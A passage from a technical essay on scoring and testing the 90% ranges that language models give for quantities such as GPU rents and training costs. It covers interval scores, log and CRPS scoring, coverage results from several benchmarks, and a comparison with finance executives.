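The second range is the shortest possible one with 90% coverage, but it scores worse. A tester can't fix this by switching to a score that favours the shortest range, because Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that no such score exists for realistic sets of distributions. They also showed that the interval score is essentially the only proper choice for equal tails if the score must treat misses above and below alike and stay the same when the same amount is added to both bounds and the true value. This is another reason for a question to specify the two 5% tails.

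### Scoring in logarithms

Scores in dollars don't average well across quantities of different size. A range of $50 million to $200 million for the cost of a training run scores at least 150 million, and beside that number an H100 rent has no effect on the average. The remedy is to take logarithms of the two bounds and the true value, and then compute the score:

log interval score = ln(u ÷ l) + (2 ÷ α) × ln(factor by which the true value lies outside)

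The first term is the logarithm of the width ratio. "$2 to $4" has a log width of 0.69 and the training-run range has one of 1.39. These figures stay the same if the tester converts dollars to yuan, or prices a server with eight GPUs instead of one GPU. Here are ranges A and B again:

| True rent | Log score of A | Log score of B |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 0.26 + 20 × 0.14 = 3.12 | 0.98 |
| $2.30 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

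The ranking is the same as in dollars, but this form changes how much each question counts when a tester averages over rents, token prices and training costs. Epstein and colleagues score ranges this way, as do Qin and Andriushchenko.

Logarithms suit prices because prices tend to change by percentages. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument for epidemics, which also grow and shrink by multiplication. A miss on the log scale is roughly a percentage error, and dividing it by the time elapsed gives the error in the average growth rate. For a one-year H100 contract, the range "$1.50 to $2.00" scored 0.29 in October 2025, when the price was $1.70, and 3.51 in March 2026, when it was $2.35. The upper bound allowed for growth of about 3.3% a month over that period, but the price grew by about 6.7% a month.

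Scoring in dollars also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates that are off by the same factor. If a million tokens cost $1.00, a range that ends at $0.50 misses by 50 cents and a range that starts at $2.00 misses by a dollar, though each is off by a factor of two. Scoring on a log scale gives both misses the same penalty.

Bosse and colleagues used European forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths to test whether logarithms put large and small quantities on an equal footing. For case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000, the expected scores on the log scale differed by a factor of only about 2. The change of scale also affected which forecasting models scored best on average. Log-scale scoring penalized models more for failing to foresee an upswing while numbers were still low, and less for missing a peak.

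One reason to score in the original units is that larger absolute errors can matter more. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. A buyer could likewise argue that the same percentage error matters more on a $100 million contract than on a $100 one. Scoring in dollars seems right for deciding whether to rely on a model for a particular purchase, and scoring on a logarithmic scale for learning how well it sets ranges in general.

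The log version is still proper because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of prices. If a price has a 5% chance of being below $2.00, its logarithm has a 5% chance of being below ln 2.00, so the best bounds are still the same prices. Gneiting and Raftery's proof covers any transformation that never reverses the order. But the tester has to take logarithms before scoring. Bosse and colleagues warn that taking the logarithm of finished scores makes them improper, and in their simulated example overconfident models then scored best. Dividing a score by the true value to put large and small quantities on one scale can also make it improper.

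The method fails at zero and below. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so "$0 to $4" has an infinite width, and negative numbers have no logarithm. One common fix is to add a small constant to every figure. Bosse and colleagues advise that the constant makes little difference to values more than 5 times its size and almost none to values more than 50 times its size. This works for the true value and the upper bound but not for a lower bound of zero, where the score depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. With a constant of one cent, "$0 to $4" has a log width of 6.0, and with a tenth of a cent, 8.3.

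It is better to avoid the problem when writing the question. For a rent, the tester can require a lower bound above zero. For a quantity that can be negative, such as the yearly percentage change in a price, the tester can ask for the ratio of the new price to the old one, which is always positive. A fall of 20% becomes 0.8.

Some models will give unusable or infinite ranges. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) scores only the finite ranges and reports the share of infinite ones separately. That share has to appear beside the score, since a model could otherwise improve its average by giving infinite ranges for the hardest questions. When comparing two models, the tester should use only questions for which both gave usable, finite ranges.

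### Scores for a whole distribution

A 90% range gives only two points of a model's distribution. A tester who wants to judge the whole distribution can use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is the true value, and 1{x ≥ y} is the F of a perfect forecast, which is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the model's F and the perfect one over all possible prices. It is measured in dollars, and lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its distance from y.

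An equivalent formula is easier to use with a list of possible values. The CRPS is their average distance from the truth minus half their average distance from one another. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to $2, $3 and $4, and the true price is $3. The average distance from the truth is $0.67. The average distance between two values drawn independently from the list is $0.89, counting the third of draws in which both values are the same. The CRPS is $0.67 minus half of $0.89, or about $0.22.

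Models usually state a few ranges rather than a full distribution, and the *weighted interval score* (WIS) handles those. It combines a median m with K ranges at different nominal levels:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all ranges of (α ÷ 2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

The weight α ÷ 2 cancels the multiplier 2 ÷ α, so a dollar of distance outside any range adds the same amount. Without it, a miss by the 90% range would swamp everything else. Suppose a model gives a median of $2.80, a 50% range of $2.50 to $3.10 and a 90% range of $2.00 to $4.00, and the true rent is $3.40:

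| Part of the forecast | Unweighted | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 50% range | 0.60 + 4 × 0.30 = 1.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 90% range | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to 0.85, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 0.34. The 90% range contained the rent, so checking only that range would have counted the forecast as a success without showing that it was somewhat low.

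With many evenly spaced ranges, the WIS comes close to the CRPS. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard for evaluating probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked forecasters for a median and 11 ranges.

Bracher and colleagues compared two models that forecast flu a week ahead. Their 80% ranges were about equally wide on average. One model's ranges contained every observation, and the other's contained 88%. The second model was closer to the nominal 80%, but its weighted interval score (WIS) was worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25, because its misses incurred large penalties.

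Both the CRPS and the WIS take into account how close a forecast is to the true value, which not every proper score does. The *logarithmic score* (not to be confused with the interval score in logarithms) depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues constructed a case with a true count of 190, in which one forecast had an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first did better on the logarithmic score because its greater spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second did better on the WIS, where lower is better, with 88.9 against 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). Someone ordering hospital beds or setting aside money for GPUs would have been better off with the second forecast.

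One range per question is enough to find out whether a model's 90% ranges are too narrow. Asking for more ranges or percentiles is useful when the tester is comparing models, or when buyers will use different parts of the distribution, such as the median for a budget and the 95th percentile for a reserve. It also helps when questions are scarce, because a calibrated 90% range misses only one time in ten, so most questions reveal little about where the bounds should be, whereas a 50% range misses half the time.

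Asking for five percentiles (the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th) is probably a good compromise. A model asked for 23 could easily fill them in with a formula. A longer request may also change the range the model would have given on its own, so a tester interested in unprompted ranges should collect those separately.

### Misses above and below

Coverage treats a true value above the range and one below it as the same failure. A tester should count them separately, because they call for different corrections. Here are four invented models, each with 100 questions and 90% ranges:

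| Model | True value below the range | True value above the range | Coverage | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 90% | None visible |
| Q | 12 | 13 | 75% | Ranges too narrow |
| R | 1 | 24 | 75% | Ranges too low |
| S | 0 | 10 | 90% | Ranges too low and probably too wide |

Q and R have the same coverage, but Q needs wider ranges, while R mostly needs higher ones. Widening R's ranges on both sides would reduce lower bounds that are already low enough. Model S has perfect coverage and would pass any test of coverage alone. Staleness tends to produce counts like those of R and S, because an old range misses on the side the quantity has moved towards.

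Chance can also produce uneven counts. If misses are independent and equally likely on either side, 10 misses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, and 20 misses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time. Model S's split of 10 to 0 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

How far true values fall outside the range matters, as well as how often they do. The interval score has three parts, which Bracher and colleagues recommend showing separately: the width of the range, a penalty for true values below it and a penalty for true values above it. *EpiFlow* calls the penalty for true values below the range "under prediction", which can be confusing because the forecast was too high. The labels "truth below" and "truth above" are harder to misread.

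If a model has given all five percentiles, the tester can also count how many true values fall into each of the six gaps between and beyond them. For a calibrated model, 100 questions should put about 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5 true values in the gaps, from lowest to highest. Too many in both outer gaps means that the distributions are too narrow, and too many in the middle gaps means that they are too wide. Too many in the top gaps means that the model's figures are generally too low. The median gives the simplest check, since about half the true values should be above it.

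### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model's true coverage is 90% and a tester asks 100 independent questions. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured coverage and the true one, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

A measured coverage of 80% would then be more than three standard errors too low, which would be strong evidence of overprecision. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 questions.

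The formula is unreliable for small tests. If all 20 ranges in a test contain the true value, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's coverage were known to be exactly 100%. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 83% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on the *central limit theorem*, the usual bell-curve approximation, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

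Dependence between questions is a bigger problem for prices. A tester with 100 questions may have only ten series, such as H100 rents or the price of tokens at a fixed level of capability, with ten dates for each. If a model misses the September rent because the market has risen, it will probably miss October's too. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, warn that treating dependent observations as independent leads to overconfidence, because their number overstates the amount of information. They replace that number with a smaller *effective sample size*.

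Suppose the correlation between hits and misses within a series is 0.3, and that different series are independent. The variance of the measured coverage then rises by a factor of:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor, rising from 3 points to about 5.8. The 100 questions carry as much information as 27 independent ones, and a measured coverage of 80% is only 1.7 standard errors below 90%, a gap that chance could explain.

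| Design | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 series, 1 date each | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 10 series, 10 dates each | 100 | 5.8 points |
| 10 series, 20 dates each | 200 | 5.5 points |
| 20 series, 10 dates each | 200 | 4.1 points |

Doubling the number of series helps a lot more than doubling the number of dates, which makes little difference. Even with an unlimited number of dates, ten series would be worth only about 33 independent questions.

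Nobody knows the correlation beforehand, but a tester can avoid estimating it by *resampling whole series*. With ten series, the tester draws ten at random with replacement and keeps all the questions in each, so H100 rents might appear twice in a draw and token prices not at all. The tester computes the coverage and average score for that draw, repeats this several thousand times, and uses the spread of the results as the standard error. Drawing individual questions instead would break up the series and give a standard error close to the misleading 3 points.

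The same procedure works for comparing two models. The tester computes the difference between their scores in every draw, so a market jump that worsened both scores largely cancels out. This is useful because, as Bracher and colleagues note, the most common statistical test for comparing forecasters has no widely accepted version for several related series.

With only ten series, resampling understates the standard error by about 5% even when nothing else is wrong. It also assumes that the series are independent, but rents for the H100 and for Nvidia's newer chips are not. Such series belong in one group, which the tester draws or leaves out as a whole. A test made up entirely of GPU rents might then contain only one or two groups, too few for any calculation to give a reliable estimate of the model's coverage on fast-changing quantities in general.

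## How often models' ranges contain the true value

Researchers have tested models' ranges on thousands of numerical questions. No test focused on GPU rents or training costs, so the results only suggest what to expect there. The tests help determine whether the ranges are wide enough on average and whether they are wider where the model knows less.

If a model's ranges are all too narrow by about the same factor, a reader can correct any one of them by widening it by that factor. But widening a range won't make its width informative about uncertainty if the width is unrelated to how accurate the model's estimates are.

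### Coverage on a thousand forecasting questions

For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko generated 1,000 questions from news articles, with answers dated between September 2025 and January 2026. The published training cutoffs of all 11 models they tested were before September 2025. About a quarter of the questions were about business, finance and technology, and the rest ranged from politics to sport. One question was how many million ounces the silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025 (the answer was 117.6).

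The models answered in three settings. In the *zero-shot* setting, they saw only the question. In the *background-context* setting, they also saw a short explanation of the subject. In the *agentic* setting, they could search about 320,000 news articles as often as they liked before answering. The prompt asked for a 90% range, except when the confidence level itself was being tested.

Even with search, no model reached 90%. These are the results for eight of the 11:

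| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges, with search |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

The best of these models gave ranges that missed the true value on one question in five, and the weakest model's ranges missed it on nearly four in ten. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall, though it could explain the order of the top few models.

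Coverage on real forecasts may be lower still. One published example question is about the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash "by October 2025". Another is about the yearly sum that developed countries agreed in November 2024 to give poorer ones for climate projects by 2035. A model could have found both answers in the news articles. If the full set contains many questions like these, they raise the average coverage.

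Qin and Andriushchenko also tried leaving the 90% out of the prompt:

| Model | Coverage, no level named | Coverage, 90% named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% |

When these two models chose their own confidence level, their ranges contained the true value about two times in three, as the middle column shows. This is a rough guide to how reliable a range is when no confidence level is stated. The prompt asked for a range, however, so ranges that models volunteer in conversation may contain the true value more or less often.

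GPT-5.4's average log interval score improved from 11.4 to 7.3 when the prompt named the confidence level. Some of that improvement is an artefact of the scoring, which penalized misses at the 90% rate in both cases, even though one of the prompts didn't specify a level.

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider ranges when the prompt asked for 95% confidence instead of 80% or 90%, but they didn't widen them enough. The gap between the requested confidence level and the share of ranges that contained the true value grew. This fits the large shortfall that Epstein and colleagues found when the requested level was 99%.

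### Effort, search and large numbers

Developers let users choose how much some models reason before they answer. In the background-context setting, more reasoning usually raised coverage:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | not available |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

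Opus 4.5 gained seven points, well beyond what chance would explain. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, but its three results are so close that their order may be due to chance.

Qin and Andriushchenko report that search helped overall, most of all for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But two of the stronger models had lower coverage with search than with a background paragraph at any level of effort: 74.6% against at least 76.0% for GPT-5.1, and 68.0% against at least 69.9% for Sonnet 4.5. A model should give narrower ranges after reading recent articles, but a calibrated model would narrow them only as far as 90% coverage allowed. The ranges were still too narrow with newer information, so outdated information can't fully explain the overprecision.

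Coverage also fell as the true value got larger. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. When it was above 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%.

This is odd, because the size of a number depends on the unit. A cost of $300 million is 300 in millions of dollars and 300,000,000 in dollars, but the uncertainty is the same. Perhaps the questions with large answers were on harder subjects. Models may also have confused thousands, millions and billions. On the log interval score, a range that is off by a factor of 1,000 gets a penalty of about 138 points (20 × ln 1,000). One such mistake in every 20 questions would add about 7 points to a model's average, nearly as much as GPT-5.4's whole average of 7.3.

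Answers about training runs can be hundreds of millions of dollars or 10^26 operations, and it is easy to make unit errors with numbers this large. A tester who finds that few of a model's ranges contain the true value on these questions should check for such errors before concluding that the ranges are too narrow.

### Whether ranges are wider where errors are larger

The main support so far for the knowledge reading, the link between wider ranges and larger errors in *QuantSightBench*, is weaker than it looks, because the researchers divided both the width and the error by the true value. Consider an invented model that answers "$2 to $4" to everything:

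| True value | Width ÷ true value | Error of midpoint ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| $1.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| $0.75 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

For true values below $3, the "relative width" of this fixed range rises with the error. Above $3, it falls as the error rises, but the relative error there can never exceed 1, so the largest errors all come from true values far below the range. A model that set its widths purely by convention could therefore produce a rising trend like the published one. The real trend may still partly reflect models giving wider ranges for harder questions. Using the width ratio would show whether it does, because that ratio doesn't involve the true value.

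The number of searches is more informative. Across all models, the range contained the true value about 86% of the time when the model searched once and 65% when it went through five rounds. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because harder questions need more searching, which seems right, though weaker models may also have searched more often. The models can't have widened their ranges nearly enough on the hard questions, or coverage would have been about the same in both groups. Users who can see the number of searches could treat a high number as a warning that the range is too narrow.

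These questions were about the future, where events can surprise everyone. *OpenEstimate*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, tested models on quantities that had already settled. It used 178 averages computed from three datasets: 43 on pay from the job site Glassdoor, 61 on company finance from the database PitchBook, and 74 on health from NHANES, a survey of Americans. Most of the averages were for random subgroups, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Such a figure is unlikely to be in a model's training data, but a model trained on related information can estimate it.

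The six models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, two versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3-235B, all far behind today's best. Each model chose a shape, such as a bell curve, for its probability distribution over the average, and then chose the distribution's centre and spread.

As a yardstick, Renda and colleagues estimated the same averages from a handful of real records, such as five patients or five job adverts. Here is how o4-mini compared:

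| Subject | Closer to the truth than 5 records | Closer than 30 records | CRPS relative to 5 records (below 1 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 37.0% of cases | 8.7% | 2.42 |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 1.01 |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 1.17 |

For health, o4-mini's central estimate was more accurate than an estimate based on five records three times out of four, but its full distribution scored 17% worse. Its distributions were probably too narrow in the cases it got wrong. In company finance, estimates based on thirty records did no better against the model than those based on five, presumably because a few companies with enormous funding make any small sample unreliable.

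A buyer who can collect five real price quotes may therefore learn as much from them as from a model's range. Using both is better still. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five records gave a closer estimate than the records alone in about 70% of cases, and this held for all three subjects.

The models' distributions were too narrow for company finance and health, and somewhat too wide for pay. With calibrated bell curves, 80% of true values would lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. In company finance, it took between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations to capture 80% even for the best models, so their spreads were too small by a factor of about two or more. The models overestimated more often than they underestimated on every subject, so some of the misses came from a misplaced centre.

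Renda and colleagues also checked whether each model was more uncertain about the averages it got more wrong. For health it was, and the spread was a good guide to the error. For pay and company finance it often wasn't. Health and pay are thus mirror images:

| Subject | Wide enough on average? | Wider where the error is larger? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | Not reliably |
| Company finance | No | Not reliably |
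| Health | No | Yes |

The health distributions are more useful than those for pay, even though the pay distributions have better coverage. Company finance is the closest of the three areas to compute prices, because its dollar amounts are skewed and its public records are patchy. In that area, the models failed on both coverage and usefulness.

With o4-mini and GPT-4o, the researchers also asked for five percentiles, or for a mean and a standard deviation, instead of the distribution's parameters. They varied the general instructions, o4-mini's reasoning effort and the randomness of GPT-4o's answers. None of these changes had much effect on accuracy or calibration. This doesn't conflict with the gain from naming a 90% level in *QuantSightBench*, because all three formats already specified what probability the model's numbers stood for. The two studies do differ on the effect of reasoning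 effort, but their models and tasks are too different to say why.

### With past data in the prompt

A model that is given recent data doesn't have to rely on memory that may be out of date. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o this way in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* They picked 100 random months between 1926 and 2023 and 100 stocks in each. For every stock, they gave the model five to ten years of monthly returns, without the company's name or the date. They then asked for the next month's expected return and an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the actual return would fall below the range and a 10% chance that it would fall above.

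A simple rule can do the same job: take the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns in the prompt.

| | GPT-4o | Historical percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 80% ranges | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| Average width, in percentage points | 23.4 | 25.5 |

GPT-4o's ranges contained close to 80% of actual returns, and the rule's ranges came closer to that figure. Slightly more returns fell above the model's ranges (12.7%) than below them (10.4%). Its upper bounds were a little too low, even though its central forecasts averaged 2.2% a month against an actual 1.1%.

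The three-point shortfall is not strong evidence of overprecision. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so hits within a month are probably correlated. If that correlation were 0.1 (a guess), the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and 76.9% would be only about two standard errors below the target.

When neither recall nor outdated information was a factor, GPT-4o was fairly good at turning the variation in the data it was given into a range. This suggests that models can construct a reasonable 80% range, and that low coverage elsewhere comes more from difficulty judging what they don't know.

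The test can't establish that, however, because the prompt showed how wide the range should be as well as supplying recent data. A model could get near 80% by roughly copying two percentiles from the list, without recognising what it didn't know. The tested model's bounds did follow the matching percentiles of each stock's past returns, so volatile stocks presumably got wider ranges. That is the right behaviour, but it shows that the model responded to the volatility in the data, not that it recognised a gap in its own knowledge.

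Chen and colleagues also didn't ask about the same stocks without the data, so we can't tell from their study how much the data helped. A tester could measure this by asking the same question with and without the recent figures, then comparing the range's centre and width ratio separately.

The result also might not carry over to prices. The spread of a stock's monthly returns is fairly stable, so the past ten years are a good guide to next month. But a price can move to a new level and stay there. Even a complete history of H100 rental prices up to October 2025 would not have indicated the rise that followed.

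### Finance executives do worse

People also give ranges that are too narrow. Chen and colleagues took their question's wording from a survey of American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, which Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). Between 2001 and 2011, the executives gave more than 13,300 forecasts of the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

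| | GPT-4o | Finance executives |
|---|---|---|
| What they forecast | One stock's return over the next month | The S&P 500's return over the next year |
| Past returns in the question | Five to ten years | None |
| Coverage of 80% ranges | 76.9% | 36.3% |
| Average width, in percentage points | 23.4 | 14.5 |
| Width between the historical 10th and 90th percentiles | 25.5 | 42.2 |

The executives' ranges were about a third as wide as history suggests, and only 3.4% of executives gave a range wider than the historical one. This narrowness is enough to explain their low coverage. If yearly returns follow a bell curve with the historical spread, a range 14.5 points wide would contain at most about 34% of them.

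The 36.3% is less certain than it would be if the 13,300 forecasts were independent, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same market return. In early 2008, for instance, 280 executives answered and none of their ranges contained the return. The comparison of widths isn't affected, because it doesn't depend on how the market turned out.

Executives also failed to widen their ranges enough when markets were turbulent. They lowered their lower bounds, but their coverage was still worst in those periods, and even in the calmest quarters it reached only 59%. In *QuantSightBench*, coverage was similarly lowest on the questions that took the most searching.

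Experience helped very little. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues followed the survey to 2017 in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020) and found that 24.0% of ranges in the later years contained the true value. After a miss, an executive's next range was about 2 points wider on average, although based on history it should have been about 40 points wide in total. By an executive's ninth miss, the researchers found no widening.

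Chen and colleagues conclude from the gap between 76.9% and 36% that language models gauge risk better than humans, but the comparison is unfair to the executives. The model was given years of returns, while the executives answered a short survey from memory and forecast a different quantity over a period twelve times as long. A fair test would show the executives the same list of returns, or hide it from the model. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) has since compared how optimistic GPT-5.4 and executives from the same survey were, but it did not compare their ranges.

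The survey shows that overly narrow ranges aren't unique to AI. Models may have learned to give such ranges from human writing, but low coverage among both people and models doesn't prove a common cause.

### Models released since mid-2026

All the model results above come from models that their developers have since replaced. The newest models in *QuantSightBench* are from early 2026, and those in *OpenEstimate* and the stock-return study are older. The few results for newer models are mixed.

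The best evidence comes from economics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave six models the published plans of economic studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked what effects the studies would find. The models had no search tool, and each forecast only results that appeared after its cutoff. They gave 80% ranges for up to 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The ranges contained the effect the study found between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, the figure was 65.3%, the only one clearly below 80%. With so few papers (21 in GPT-6 Astra's case), the test could easily have missed a shortfall of a few points.

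It would be natural to conclude that newer models have fixed the problem, but two of the older models were also in *QuantSightBench*, and they make this doubtful:

| Model | Shortfall on news questions, with search (90% ranges) | Shortfall on economic studies (80% ranges) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15 points | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 points | About 5 points at most |

GPT-5.1 was equally overprecise on both tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better on the economic studies, so at least part of the good coverage comes from the task. The plans described each study in detail, and the prompt told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and chance variation in the sample. A question about the price of an H100 usually includes neither detailed background nor instructions about which uncertainties to allow for.

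Vivalt also found that wider ranges went with larger errors. This evidence is better than the trend in *QuantSightBench*, because the widths and errors are in units of the outcome's standard deviation, which doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Some of the extra width may reflect small samples, though, because small studies give noisier results and a model can often read the sample size in the study's plan.

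GPT-6 Astra did far worse on *CausalDS* (2026), a test in which AI agents analyse data and estimate the effect of one thing on another. Every model's 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's contained it 46% of the time. That figure is imprecise because a run had at most 34 of these tasks, but it is too low for chance to explain. The agents had all the data they needed, but they had to choose a sound method and calculate the width, whereas with the stock returns a model could see roughly the right width in the data. Supplying data seems to improve coverage only when the uncertainty is easy to see in it.

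Models also have difficulty with quantities that grow quickly. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 models forecast simulated worlds, including games of FreeCiv, in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities and fight wars. The models read a report on each game at turn 60 and gave percentiles for later turns. The researchers then replayed each game 1,000 times from that point. The 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of the outcomes, depending on the model.

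Lee and colleagues point out that coverage this low can come from misplaced ranges as well as narrow ones. Most quantities in the game grew strongly after turn 60, and the models didn't allow for enough growth. At 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, when 25% should have been. A rule that added the average change from other games to the current value did better than every model.

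The same thing happened with real data on measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962, where 82% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile at 20 weeks. The best current models might do better at high reasoning settings, because the researchers used the lowest settings available for the games, and the 24 models included small and old ones such as GPT-5 Nano and o4-mini.

This is probably the most relevant result for a quantity that multiplies from year to year, such as the compute in the largest training runs, because the ranges may need to move up more than widen.

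## Comparing a stated range with repeated answers and token probabilities

Coverage and interval scores require true values, but a tester can compare a model's stated range with the spread of its repeated answers without them. This comparison works even for quantities nobody can look up, such as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. It tests inward honesty, meaning whether the range is wide when the model's answers vary and narrow when they agree.

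### Fifty answers to one question

The tester first asks for a 90% range, with the date, unit and price series fixed. The tester then asks for a single number 50 times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers aren't in the model's input. The 5% and 95% points of the 50 numbers form a second range. The simplest way to find them is to sort the numbers and take the third lowest and the third highest.

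Here is an invented set of answers about the hourly rent of an H100:

| Answer | $2.00 | $2.25 | $2.50 | $2.75 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times given | 2 | 5 | 22 | 8 | 11 | 2 |

The sampled range is $2.25 to $3.00, a width ratio of 1.33. If the answers are independent, a range found this way contains about 88% of the model's distribution on average, give or take 4 or 5 points. Fifty answers are therefore enough for only a rough comparison of widths.

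Suppose the same model's stated range was "$2 to $4". Its log interval score is 0.69 whether the true rent is $2.74 or $3.53. The sampled range scores better at $2.74 (0.29) and much worse at $3.53 (3.54). The tester needs many questions to tell which kind of range is better. It also helps to ask for the range about ten times and use the median of each bound, because a single stated range is only one sample of the model's answers.

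Across many questions, the tester can check whether the stated widths rise and fall with the sampled ones. These invented width ratios are for two models whose single answers vary equally:

| Question | Sampled range, both models | Model A's stated range | Model B's stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's revenue last year | 1.02 | 1.05 | 2 |
| The rent of an H100 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| The cost of a training run | 6 | 4 | 2 |

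Model A's stated ranges are wider when its repeated answers vary more, as the knowledge reading predicts. Model B fits the convention reading instead, because its upper bound is always twice its lower bound. Neither result shows that the ranges contain the true value often enough, because a model's stated range and the range of its sampled answers could agree closely and both be too narrow.

### Temperature and wording

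The spread of the answers depends on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it uses the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest token. If each price were a single token, the effect would look like this:

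| Price | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| $2.50 | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| $3.00 | 20% | 30% | 33% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves the 5% point from $2.00 to $2.50 and reduces the width ratio from 1.5 to 1.2, although the model is the same. A temperature of 1 is the natural choice for the test, and the tester should report it. Some services also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which trims the tails, so the tester should turn that off where possible.

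*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) measured how temperature affects a model's ability to produce random draws from a known distribution. It collected 100 answers per task and tested statistically whether they could have come from the right distribution. On tasks in text and code, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super passed about 5% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and about 40% at 1.2. For a weaker model, OLMo 3 7B, a higher temperature mostly produced more values far from where they should have been. Raising the temperature until the spread looks reasonable can therefore add noise unrelated to what the model knows.

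Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping from Meaning* that the spread of a model's answers to one phrasing of a question may not reflect its uncertainty about the question itself. Using 1,000 trivia and general-knowledge questions from each of two datasets, they compared six answers to one phrasing with one answer to each of six paraphrases. The spread across paraphrases better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and paraphrasing didn't reduce accuracy.

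For numbers, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages

Suppose the logarithms of a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.10 within each wording, and the averages of the wordings differ with a standard deviation of 0.15. Answers to one wording would give a 90% range whose upper end is about 1.39 times its lower end. Answers to all the wordings would give a ratio of about 1.81. Ten answers to each of five wordings are therefore more informative than 50 answers to one, provided that every wording refers to the same price. Changing "the rent of an H100" to "the cost of an H100" would add spread caused by the change in the question.

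Taking more samples does not remove this sensitivity to wording. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that extra samples made inconsistencies in models' confidence easier to see, so the inconsistencies came from the models' distributions, not from sampling noise. Explicit reasoning didn't remove the sensitivity either.

### Reading the probabilities directly

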